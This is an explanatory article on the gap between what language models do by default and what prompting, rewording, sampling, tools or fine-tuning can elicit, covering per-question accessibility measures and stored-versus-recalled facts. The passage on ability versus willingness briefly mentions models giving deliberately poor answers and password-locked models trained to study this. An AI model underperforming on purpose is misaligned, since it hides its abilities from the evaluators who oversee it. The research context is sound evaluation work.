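# The gap between what language models do by default and what they can do when prompted

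## What it means for an ability to be expressed or accessible

A large language model is a program that continues text, and how well it answers depends partly on how the user asks. A model may fail a task when asked plainly but succeed when the user rewords the request, tells it to reason first, or lets it try several times. *Elicitation* is the search for conditions that bring out an ability a model already has. It matters because a model's score under one set of conditions can understate what it does under another.

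For example, a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times, and it advised walking every time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reprints answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that make the same mistake. When Jo added an expert role to the prompt, all 20 answers were still wrong. When Jo also added STAR, a template from job-interview coaching that made the model write out the situation, task, action and result in that order, 17 of 20 answers were right, even though the template contained no facts about cars. When Jo kept the role but replaced the template with the fact that the user's car was parked in her driveway, only 6 of 20 were right.

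The transcripts suggest why. In all 17 correct answers, the model had written a task line about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones the line was about getting the person there. Once the model has written this line, it generates the rest of its answer from text that includes it.

This is a pilot with one model and one question, and 17 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model with a general lean towards driving would get this question right. Their control is to ask about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, where walking is fine, and see whether the answer changes. Jo ran no such control. Li and colleagues found a prompt that raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement, yet did not help it tell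 such questions from near-identical ones without the requirement. The car wash case therefore shows that a prompt can move a model's answers from 0% to 85% correct, but not how much of that change comes from reasoning about the car.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This is called *sampling*, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

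A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, then at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Lower temperatures favour the most probable token more strongly. A token four times as probable as another at temperature 1 is about seven times as probable at 0.7, the setting Jo used. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should match exactly, and they nearly do. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated identical questions at temperature 0 and found that answers switched between correct and incorrect in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because the computing systems that serve the models are not perfectly reproducible.

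Developers first train a language model to predict text. The resulting *base model* may respond to a question with four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason. This difference matters for testing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A base model that cannot reply in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the correct completion than to the incorrect one.

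Many post-trained models also generate text before they answer, either because the user asked for step-by-step reasoning or because they learned to do so in post-training. Here, *thinking* means that text, whether or not the model has an inner life.

### Conditions and gaps

Any test of a model happens under some fixed prompt, settings and tools. Call the first such arrangement the *default condition*, and what the model achieves there its *expressed capability*. An *access condition* is a stated set of changes to the prompt, the number of attempts or the tools, and what the model achieves with those changes is its *accessible capability*. If s(c) is the share of questions the model answers correctly under condition c, then the *elicitation gap* between default d and access condition a is

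s(a) − s(d).

Both capabilities depend on the prompt as well as the model, as Jo's figures show. If the default is the bare question, adding the role and the template gives a gap of 85 points, while adding the role and the note about the user's car gives a gap of 30. If the default already includes the template, the note adds only 10 points, raising the score from 85% to 95%. A developer whose default included every aid Jo tried would start at 100% and find no gap. The gap for Sonnet 4.5 therefore has no definite size until both the default and the comparison prompt are specified.

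A label such as "with the STAR template" also doesn't specify the conditions precisely enough. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the question on the successor model, Sonnet 4.6. With the template alone, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When the template was placed inside two longer prompts, of the sort used in commercial products, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 out of 20 with the other.

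Averaging over prompts is one way to try to avoid this relativity. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present when a model's average score, over a range of questions and prompts, exceeds a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. A capability that fails this standard but responds to prompting or to direct adjustment of the model's internal activity counts as latent, and one that needs training counts as absent. The definition is useful, but someone still has to choose which prompts to include. The same ability would count as present in Sonnet 4.5 if the range contained many STAR templates, but not if it consisted of casual questions.

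Which capabilities count as accessible depends on who is using the model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, matches its experiments to attackers with different levels of prompting skill, expertise and computing power. The same model can have different accessible capabilities for a novice and a well-equipped team.

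### Forms of access

Testers can help a model in many ways, from rewording the prompt to examining the model's internal numbers. The table lists these methods roughly in order of how far each departs from simply asking, and gives a reason to doubt what a success with each one shows.

| Form of access | What the tester does | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Asks the same thing in other words | Whether the new wording carries a hint |
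| Asking for reasoning | Has the model generate thinking before its answer | Whether the instructions supply a method |
| Giving examples | Puts solved cases into the prompt | Whether the examples taught the task |
| Sampling again | Draws several answers to one prompt | Whether a right answer was luck |
| Adding tools | Connects a calculator, a search engine or a program interpreter | Whether the tool did the work |
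| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further, which changes its parameters | Whether the training taught the ability |
| Reading internal states | Measures the numbers inside the model as it processes the question | Whether the model can use what is there |

This order is approximate. A worked example can give away far more than a second sample, and a rewording can contain a hint. When Jo followed each wrong answer by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 95% of the bare-question trials. Jo concedes that the follow-up was leading.

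Rewording, asking for reasoning and giving examples count as prompting because they change only the input text. The other methods serve mainly as comparisons. Repeated sampling shows how much chance affects the results. If five draws from one prompt produce as many successes as one draw from each of five prompts, the different wordings contributed nothing. Comparing results with and without tools separates what the model does alone from what it does with its surrounding software, the *harness*. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute of this kind over letter puzzles, on which models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers took this as a failure to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did poorly without a program interpreter.

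Fine-tuning is another way to test for an ability. If training on a few examples produces an ability that no prompt had produced, the model may already have had it and the prompts failed to elicit it, or the training may have created it. Researchers can also find information in a model's internal states that doesn't appear in any of its answers. They usually do this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some fact, such as whether a statement is true, from those states.

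Reading a model's token probabilities falls somewhere between sampling and probing. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this method with prompting on grammar. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", or can ask the model in a prompt which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the prompt perfectly would give identical results. Across four experiments with six models, the direct reading almost always did best, and the two measures agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. The models were small or early by current standards, and Hu and Levy had to leave out chat models because OpenAI did not disclose their token probabilities. With newer models too, a wrong answer to a question about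 a sentence does not prove that the model lacks the grammar.

The AI Security Institute's list of elicitation techniques includes prompting, tools, choosing the best of several answers, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. That range covers everything on the list, so it is weak evidence of what prompting achieves alone.

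### Choosing a prompt before or after seeing the answers

An invented example shows how much depends on when the tester chooses. Take 100 questions and three prompts, each of which gets 60 questions right. The successes overlap only in part: 35 questions come out right under all three prompts, 25 under exactly two, 25 under exactly one, and 15 under none. So 85 questions have a right answer somewhere. That 85% is the *latent share*, and the 35% that come out right every time is the *reliable share*. (The corresponding figure for a single question, the probability of a right answer across equivalent wordings, is its *accessibility*.)

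Suppose a model scores 60 with each of three prompts, but gets different questions right with each. If a tester must choose one prompt in advance, the elicitation gap is zero, whichever prompt is the default. A tester who looks at the answers first, and then credits the model with its best prompt on each question, reports a score of 85 and a gap of 25 points. Those extra points depend on the answer key. A user with a new question has no key, so they can't tell which of the three prompts happens to work.

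The 85% in the example is attainable when someone can check the answers, as when a programmer runs code that a model wrote. The access condition is then three attempts plus a checker, and the fair comparison is three attempts at a single prompt plus the same checker. This comparison is necessary because chance alone can produce a large latent share. If wording had no effect and each answer were an independent draw with a 60% chance of being right, the share of questions with at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, which is more than the 85%.

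Picking the one prompt that scores best on the whole test can also mislead. If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%, their measured scores on 100 questions will typically be off by about 5 points. If those errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average. A tester who reports that score is reporting a 9-point gap that is due entirely to chance. On new questions, the winning prompt would fall back to about 60%.

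The solution is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and measure the gap on another. The tester can also choose a rule, such as "use the second prompt for arithmetic", as long as they do so using only the first set. The AI Security Institute's protocol has related requirements: a proper baseline, no leakage of test material into prompt design, and attention to whether the practice questions resemble the test questions.

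### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a similar problem with human speakers. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge in real situations. Speech contains false starts and slips because speakers have limited memory and their attention wanders. On Chomsky's account, linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker who is unaffected by these limits.

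Psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to study minds that cannot explain themselves. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet in experiments that measure only where they look, they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. The same reasoning can also confirm that a difference in performance reflects a difference in competence. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim sign language in case chimpanzees could not speak only because of their vocal tracts, but Nim still failed to acquire its grammar.

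Firestone wants comparisons between humans and machines to meet this standard and suggests three ways to do so: place human limits on the machine, place machine limits on the human, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one case, image-recognition networks that had to pick from a fixed list of labels called patterns of visual noise a "crossword puzzle". When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

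Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models did not get. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The response format can matter as much as this preparation. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) contrasts tests in which a model must produce an answer with tests in which it only has to choose one.

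The analogy with human competence has limits. Millière and Rathkopf restate competence without the word "knowledge", as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. People know roughly what those conditions are for a human speaker, such as enough memory and no distractions, but nobody has a similar list for a language model. The STAR template was close to ideal for one question about a car wash and may be useless for the next question. Accessible capability is therefore defined relative to a named condition rather than ideal conditions.

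The linguist Roni Katzir goes further and denies that the distinction applies. As Hu and Levy report his argument, the text so far and the model's parameters completely determine the probabilities of the next word, and the model always computes them in full. Memory lapses cannot interfere and extra time would not help, so any failure is a failure of competence. The claim about time now looks wrong, since models solve harder problems when they can generate more thinking. But Katzir is right that a given text always yields the same probabilities. What changes between a default and an access condition is the text, the number of answers sampled or the tools available, and some of the credit for a better answer may belong to that change. For example, a prompt full of solved equations might teach the model algebra, whereas a calculator would not.

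Firestone's examples have this problem. Some image networks classify a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant. After researchers trained them on pictures in which texture didn't indicate what the object was, the networks classified by shape instead. Firestone concludes that they could have done so all along but had never needed to. One could equally say that the new training taught them to use shape.

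*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against the double standard of demanding near-perfect scores from a network before granting it human-like competence, while dismissing human mistakes as performance errors.

### Ability and willingness

A model sometimes fails a test because it refuses to answer. Post-training teaches chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon, so a test of dangerous knowledge on these models measures both knowledge and refusal. The mirror test for animals has a similar problem. As Millière and Rathkopf note, an animal that ignores a painted mark on its own body may recognise its reflection but have no interest in removing the mark.

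"Unwilling" here means only that training has made a refusal or a weaker answer the favoured response to that kind of request. The car wash failure is different, since Sonnet 4.5 attempted the question and got it wrong. Rewording a prompt to remove a refusal can raise a score a lot, but the gain doesn't show whether the model had trouble recalling a fact or working through a problem. Testers can usually tell refusals from inability by counting refusals separately, because they are easy to see in the text. Deliberately poor answers are harder to identify because they look the same as ignorance. To study them, researchers train *password-locked models* to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, so they know in advance that the model has the ability.

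## The same question in different words

The invented example with three prompts had a latent share of 85% and a reliable share of 35%. To measure these shares for a real model, a tester needs many wordings of each question and some assurance that they all mean the same thing.

Early studies of wording compared scores on whole tasks. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and found that the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 points. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (*State of What Art?*, 2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and found that the wording affected both the scores and the ranking of 20 models. A score for a whole task can't show whether a model gets the same questions right each time, so Faghih and colleagues measured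 success question by question.

### Making and checking the wordings

The researchers have GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite benchmark questions. Sometimes they ask it to change the structure, such as by reordering the clauses, using synonyms or turning a question into a statement. Other times they ask for a formal, casual, polite, confident, neutral, supportive or inquisitive tone.

Each rewrite must then pass three filters. A word-overlap filter removes near copies. It divides the number of words a rewrite shares with the original by the length of the shorter text, and rejects anything above 0.8. Next, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini must both classify the rewrite as equivalent to the original, with no constraint added or removed. Finally, a small model scores whether each text follows from the other, and both scores must be above 0.75. Checking both directions matters because a rewrite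 that drops a detail may follow from the original even though the original doesn't follow from it.

Five people judged 1,072 pairs of wordings from three of the benchmarks, and their judgments matched the filters' results in 97% to 98% of cases. Even a small error rate matters, because a question counts as reliable only if the model succeeds on every wording. If 2.5% of the accepted rewrites changed the question, about 16% of sets of seven rewrites would contain at least one such rewrite.

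In an earlier study, *Same Question, Different Answers*, the same group (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counted how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across all wordings. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge to check the rewrites of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised agreement with people from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The share of questions with a mismatch then fell only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, but it halved for GPT-4.1-mini, from 2.7% to 1.4%. Bad rewrites therefore seem to explain little of the instability in weak models, but perhaps half of the small amount in a strong one.

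### From wordings to a profile

The accessibility of a question q, written A_q, is the chance that a model answers it correctly in a randomly drawn wording, with the instructions, tools and scoring held fixed. The estimate is the share of tested wordings that the model answers correctly, so a model that is right on six of eight wordings has an estimated accessibility of 0.75 on that question. The values of A_q across a benchmark make up the model's *accessibility profile*. Their mean, μ, is the model's chance of success on a random question in a random wording.

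The *reliability curve* shows how the values are spread:

R(τ) = the share of questions with A_q ≥ τ.

The curve's height is the latent share just above τ = 0 and the reliable share at τ = 1. The area under the curve equals μ. A question with accessibility 0.75 raises the curve at every τ up to 0.75 but not above that, so it adds area in proportion to its accessibility.

Two further measures describe what happens when a model faces k independently drawn wordings of a question. Access@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and Reliable@k is the probability that all of them do:

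Access@k = the mean over questions of 1 − (1 − A_q)^k

Reliable@k = the mean over questions of (A_q)^k

With one wording (k = 1), Access@k and Reliable@k both equal μ. As k grows, Access@k rises towards the latent share and Reliable@k falls towards the reliable share. Access@k resembles pass@k but uses rewordings instead of repeated samples, and both count lucky guesses as successes.

Two imaginary models, Even and Split, both have a mean accessibility of 0.5. Even succeeds on half the wordings of every question, while Split succeeds on every wording of half the questions and on no wording of the rest. With five wordings, Even has an Access@5 of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.969, and a Reliable@5 of 0.5⁵, or 0.031. Split scores 0.5 on both. A programmer who can test each answer and ask again should prefer Even, which nearly always produces a working answer within five tries, but someone who needs every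 answer to be right with nobody checking should prefer Split.

Faghih and colleagues prove a general version of this as Proposition 1. If two models have equal means and their reliability curves cross once, the model with the higher curve at high τ does at least as well on Reliable@k for every k, and no better on Access@k. Even and Split meet this condition, since Even's curve stays at 1 until τ = 0.5 and then drops to 0, while Split's is flat at 0.5. The result holds because raising success rates to a power favors extreme values. With k = 2, two questions at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each to Reliable@2, for a total of 0.5, while one question at 1 and one at 0 contribute 1 in total. For Access@2 the totals are 1.5 and 1, so the even pair does better. With two wordings, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to 2μ, so at equal means a gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

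Real tests use a limited number of wordings, so estimating the chance that two wordings both succeed requires a small correction. Suppose a model succeeds on four of eight wordings. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, but this allows the same wording to be picked twice. Of the 28 pairs of different wordings, 6 contain two successes, so the better estimate is 6/28, or 0.214.

### How much depends on the wording

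Faghih and colleagues applied this method to six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models on each. The models ranged from 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, all without built-in thinking. The researchers kept only questions with at least five accepted wordings, which left 106 to 902 questions per benchmark, typically with seven to ten wordings per question. The table gives the median over models, in percent.

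| Benchmark | What it contains | Accuracy on the original wording | Reliable share | Latent share | Share that depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common false beliefs | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | Harder maths problems | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| BFCL | Requests that need a correct tool call | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |
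| GSM8K | School maths problems | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The last column gives the share of questions that a model got right in some wordings and wrong in others. It doesn't exactly match the difference between the two columns before it, because each column has its own median.

SimpleQA has the lowest figure because the models could answer so few of its questions. Wording can affect the result only if a model answers correctly in at least one wording, and the median model did so on 6.5% of SimpleQA questions. Models failed roughly nine in ten of those questions in another wording, compared with one in five on GSM8K. Some of these rare successes may be lucky guesses, and in work on facts that a model had demonstrably stored, phrasing did not matter.

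The wording of a question can also affect whether a model attempts an answer. In their earlier study, Faghih and colleagues graded SimpleQA answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B got different grades for different wordings on 47% of the questions, but only about 1% of its answers were correct, so most of those changes must have been between incorrect and not attempted.

A model's result on a benchmark's original wording of a question can differ from its results on most other wordings. On TruthfulQA, the median model's result on the original wording went against its result on the majority of wordings for 15% of questions. Some of these were questions it got wrong in the original wording but right in most wordings, and others were the reverse. Of the GSM8K questions that the median model got wrong in the original wording, it got 64% right in at least one other wording,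 but only 28% right in most of the others.

These swings mostly average out. In the earlier study of 13 models, average accuracy across wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and was more often lower than higher. The elicitation gap is therefore around zero or slightly negative when it is measured with one blindly chosen rewrite.

Faghih and colleagues had models write several paraphrases of a question before answering it, to recover answers that models give only for some wordings. On SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but five of those six also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, mainly because it declined less often. The sixth, GPT-4.1, gained 2.4 percentage points in correct answers with little change in wrong ones.

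More capable models depend on wording too, though the average effect of a paraphrase can be small. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the latter with minimal thinking, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The largest drop in accuracy across three kinds of paraphrase averaged 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. Damage to individual words, such as typos, lowered accuracy by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. Romanou and colleagues suggest that questions paraphrased by a language model may be easier to answer because the model standardises the language. If so, tests that use such paraphrases understate how much results vary among real users.

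### Models that tie on average

Two models with the same average, like Even and Split, can be good for different purposes. Faghih and colleagues looked at the 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility on a benchmark differed by at most 2 points. In 53% of these pairs, one model led on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5.

That figure is less surprising than it sounds, because Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to 2μ, so two models with exactly equal means must rank in opposite orders on these measures unless they tie on both. Proposition 1 extends this to larger k when the curves cross once. The sizes of the differences are more informative. Both differences exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs, but some were large. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and its successor LLaMA-3.1 8B had mean accessibilities within 0.1 points of each other, but the older model was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and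 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

The profile also affects how many attempts a model needs. A question with accessibility A_q takes 1/A_q attempts on average to solve. On BFCL, Qwen-3 1.7B and GPT-5.4-mini had nearly equal means, but Qwen-3 1.7B could solve more of the requests in at least one wording. It needed an average of 1.92 attempts per solvable request, compared with 1.50 for GPT-5.4-mini.

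A test can find such differences without using more model calls than usual. Faghih and colleagues simulated asking half the questions in two wordings each, instead of all the questions in one. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, the resulting estimates of mean accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 were within 5 points of their full-data values at least 95% of the time for every model.

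### Wording or chance

Some of the differences in results between wordings may be due to chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and acknowledge that they can't separate chance from the effect of wording.

Faghih and colleagues separated the effect of wording from random variation by giving four models about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of questions right, so its correctness could vary little.

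On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's repeated answers to one wording disagreed 6.6% of the time, while its answers to different wordings disagreed 17.2% of the time. If the model succeeds on a wording with probability p, two independent answers to that wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Answers to two different wordings disagree more often, by twice the variance of p across wordings. The 10.6-point difference therefore implies a variance of about 0.053, which means the model's chance of success on a question typically moved about 23 points above or below that question's average, depending on the wording.

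In the same experiment, changing the wording for each of five attempts, rather than repeating it, raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Rewording therefore has a modest benefit beyond that of retrying.

The main results used temperature 0, where chance plays a smaller part. Faghih and colleagues reran four models on all the GSM8K questions, with 6,596 wordings in total, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the individual results changed. Each question has several wordings, and a changed result on any of them alters the question's estimated accessibility, so that estimate changed for a larger share of questions, between 5.5% and 11.6%. The median model's results on GSM8K depended on wording for only 20% of questions, so some of that share may be due to chance.

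### Wording or scoring

A model can also give the right answer in a form that the scoring software doesn't recognise. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and answer format but not the question.

One way to score a model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is to compare the probabilities it gives to the answer options. Scored this way, Google's Gemma-2 had an accuracy between 25% and 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read Gemma-2's written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average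 rank correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of these questions, the model's answers were either correct under all 12 templates or incorrect under all 12. The researchers take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact. The result supports their claim about average scores, which can stay stable when gains on some questions offset losses on others. But correctness still changed with the template on 27% of questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA, a difficult science test.

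Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, show how scoring by probability can create a gap between models that have seen the same content. They trained one small model on English text and another on the same text after translating it into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, standard scoring put the first model 4.4 points ahead. Their alternative, ParaEval, adds up to five paraphrases of each answer option and scores the option by whichever version the model finds most probable:

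score of option i = the maximum over its versions j of log P(version j of option i | question).

The model's answer is the option with the highest score. Under this method, the first model trailed by 1.3 points, and its lead on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1.

ParaEval has to paraphrase the wrong options as well as the right one. When Janeiro and colleagues scored the correct option by its best paraphrase and left the wrong options unchanged, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points. They interpreted this as evidence that the original wording had hidden some of the model's knowledge, but an option is also more likely to score highest by chance when it has several wordings and the others have one. When every option had paraphrases, the English model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.5%.

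These findings weaken the early evidence, because Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by ranking the probabilities of answer options. They do less to weaken the results of Faghih and colleagues, who had models write out their answers. For SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues had several language models grade each answer, and they discarded a wording when the graders disagreed. For maths, they used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and Hua and colleagues found that such software gives results about as stable as a language-model judge does. The MMLU figure is more doubtful because it relies on extracting an answer from the model's text.

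Grading errors also affect the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording more than they affect its average accuracy. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers at random, average accuracy would fall by at most 2 points. But a question that the model answered correctly in all eight wordings would have a 15% chance of being marked wrong in at least one, which would make the model's success appear to depend on the wording.

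### What happens when the model or prompt changes

Faghih and colleagues compared profiles before and after 119 changes. These included replacing a model with a larger one from the same family, turning on Qwen3's built-in thinking, and asking models to reason step by step. The researchers also used GEPA and MIPROv2, which search automatically for better prompts. The table shows averages for some of these changes, in percent.

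| Change and benchmark | Accuracy | Reliable share | Latent share | Questions that became more / less accessible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, GSM8K | 88.0 → 94.6 | 67.7 → 81.0 | 95.7 → 97.8 | 24 / 5 |
| Larger model, MMLU | 67.2 → 75.3 | 47.0 → 56.1 | 85.8 → 90.4 | 35 / 19 |
| Built-in thinking, GSM8K | 89.6 → 92.9 | 70.5 → 78.3 | 96.4 → 97.4 | 20 / 7 |
| Built-in thinking, MMLU | 70.1 → 67.1 | 51.6 → 40.6 | 86.3 → 89.5 | 25 / 32 |
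| Step-by-step prompt, TruthfulQA | 44.4 → 45.1 | 27.0 → 27.9 | 60.1 → 60.2 | 21 / 20 |
| Automatic prompt search, TruthfulQA | 49.0 → 56.7 | 19.2 → 28.3 | 74.7 → 79.2 | 40 / 18 |
| Automatic prompt search, GSM8K | 92.2 → 89.6 | 60.0 → 57.0 | 97.2 → 97.0 | 11 / 18 |

On GSM8K, moving to a larger model raised the reliable share by 13 points and the latent share by only 2, so most of the improvement came from questions that the smaller model could already answer in some wordings. With scale, 24% of questions became more accessible and 5% became less accessible. The losses may be noise, because rerunning an unchanged model lowered the estimated accessibility of 3% to 6% of questions, but the gains are much larger than a rerun produces.

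Thinking had a different effect on MMLU. Averaged over six sizes of Qwen3, accuracy fell by 3 points. The share of questions answered correctly in every wording (the reliable share) fell by 11 points, while the share answered correctly in at least one wording (the latent share) rose by 3. Accuracy alone would have hidden much of the lost reliability in individual models. Qwen3-8B gained 6.2 points of accuracy but lost 4.4 points of reliable share, and Qwen3-32B lost 7.1 points of accuracy and 23.2 points of reliable share. The researchers did not rerun the models on MMLU, so it is unknown how much of the change was due to chance. Thinking may also have changed how the models presented their answers, which could affect the scores because scoring depends on extracting those answers.

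Romanou and colleagues also found that reasoning made little difference to robustness. With typos, missing words or extra spaces in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points of accuracy when it answered directly and 2.4 when it reasoned first.

A better prompt can make a model more dependable across wordings. Programs that search for prompts automatically raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by nearly 8 points and the share of questions answered reliably across wordings by 9. On GSM8K, where the models already did well, the same programs lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average. In the worst case, GEPA's prompt made 35% of the questions less accessible to Google's Gemma-3 4B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on TruthfulQA left average accuracy almost unchanged, but about a fifth of the questions became more accessible and another fifth less. There were no reruns on that benchmark, so it is unclear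 how many of those questions the prompt affected.

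## Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

A model that answers a question correctly in one wording but not in another has usually stored the answer. If it fails in every wording, either it never stored the fact in its parameters or it stored the fact but can't produce it when asked. Both cases count as errors in an accuracy score. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish them using only the model's answers. It calls storing a fact in the parameters *encoding* and producing it in reply to a question *recall*.

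One example is the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a model can't name the band that played its first gig there, its developers need to know whether to train it on more text or improve its recall of facts it has already stored.

### Testing storage and recall separately

Each fact in the test comes from a Wikipedia passage and links a *subject* to an *object* named later in the passage. In the fact that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club, Oasis is the subject and the Boardwalk is the object. The object is the answer to a *direct* question ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"), and the subject is the answer to a *reverse* question ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

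To test encoding, the researchers give the model the passage, cut off just before "the Boardwalk", and have it continue. Models learn by predicting what comes next in text like this, so the fact should be easiest to produce here. Chat models sometimes continue a passage in another sensible way, so a second task keeps the passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with the direct question. The researchers turn thinking off for both tasks because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

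To test knowledge, the researchers remove the passage and ask two direct and two reverse questions. In each pair, one question follows the source's wording closely and the other is more conversational.

The model answers every prompt eight times at temperature 1. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or other, and the last two marks don't count. The grade for a question q is

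g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

A model passes if g(q) is above 0.5, so with eight countable answers it needs at least five correct. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it *knows* the fact if it passes all four questions. Calderon and colleagues chose different rules because, they argue, producing the fact in any context is evidence that the model has it, while robust knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks.

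The researchers ask the model the four questions with thinking off and again with thinking on. They use the results to assign each fact to one of five *knowledge profiles*.

| Profile | Encodes the fact | Knows it without thinking | Knows it with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
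| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a model completes the Oasis passage and names the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis, but names the wrong band when asked about the Boardwalk. It encodes the fact but doesn't know it. If thinking lets it pass all four questions, the profile is recall with thinking, and otherwise it is a recall failure. A model that can't complete the passage and fails the questions without thinking might still reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. If it passes all four questions that way, the profile is inference without encoding, and otherwise it is an encoding failure. The researchers leave out a sixth combination, in which a model knows a fact without thinking but doesn't encode it, which came up in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

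### What the models stored and recalled

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten prompts each: the two encoding tasks, the four questions, and a multiple-choice version of each question. Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models with and without thinking, producing about 4.5 million answers. The table gives results for eight of the models. Each column shows a percentage of all facts, except the last, which is calculated from the other columns.

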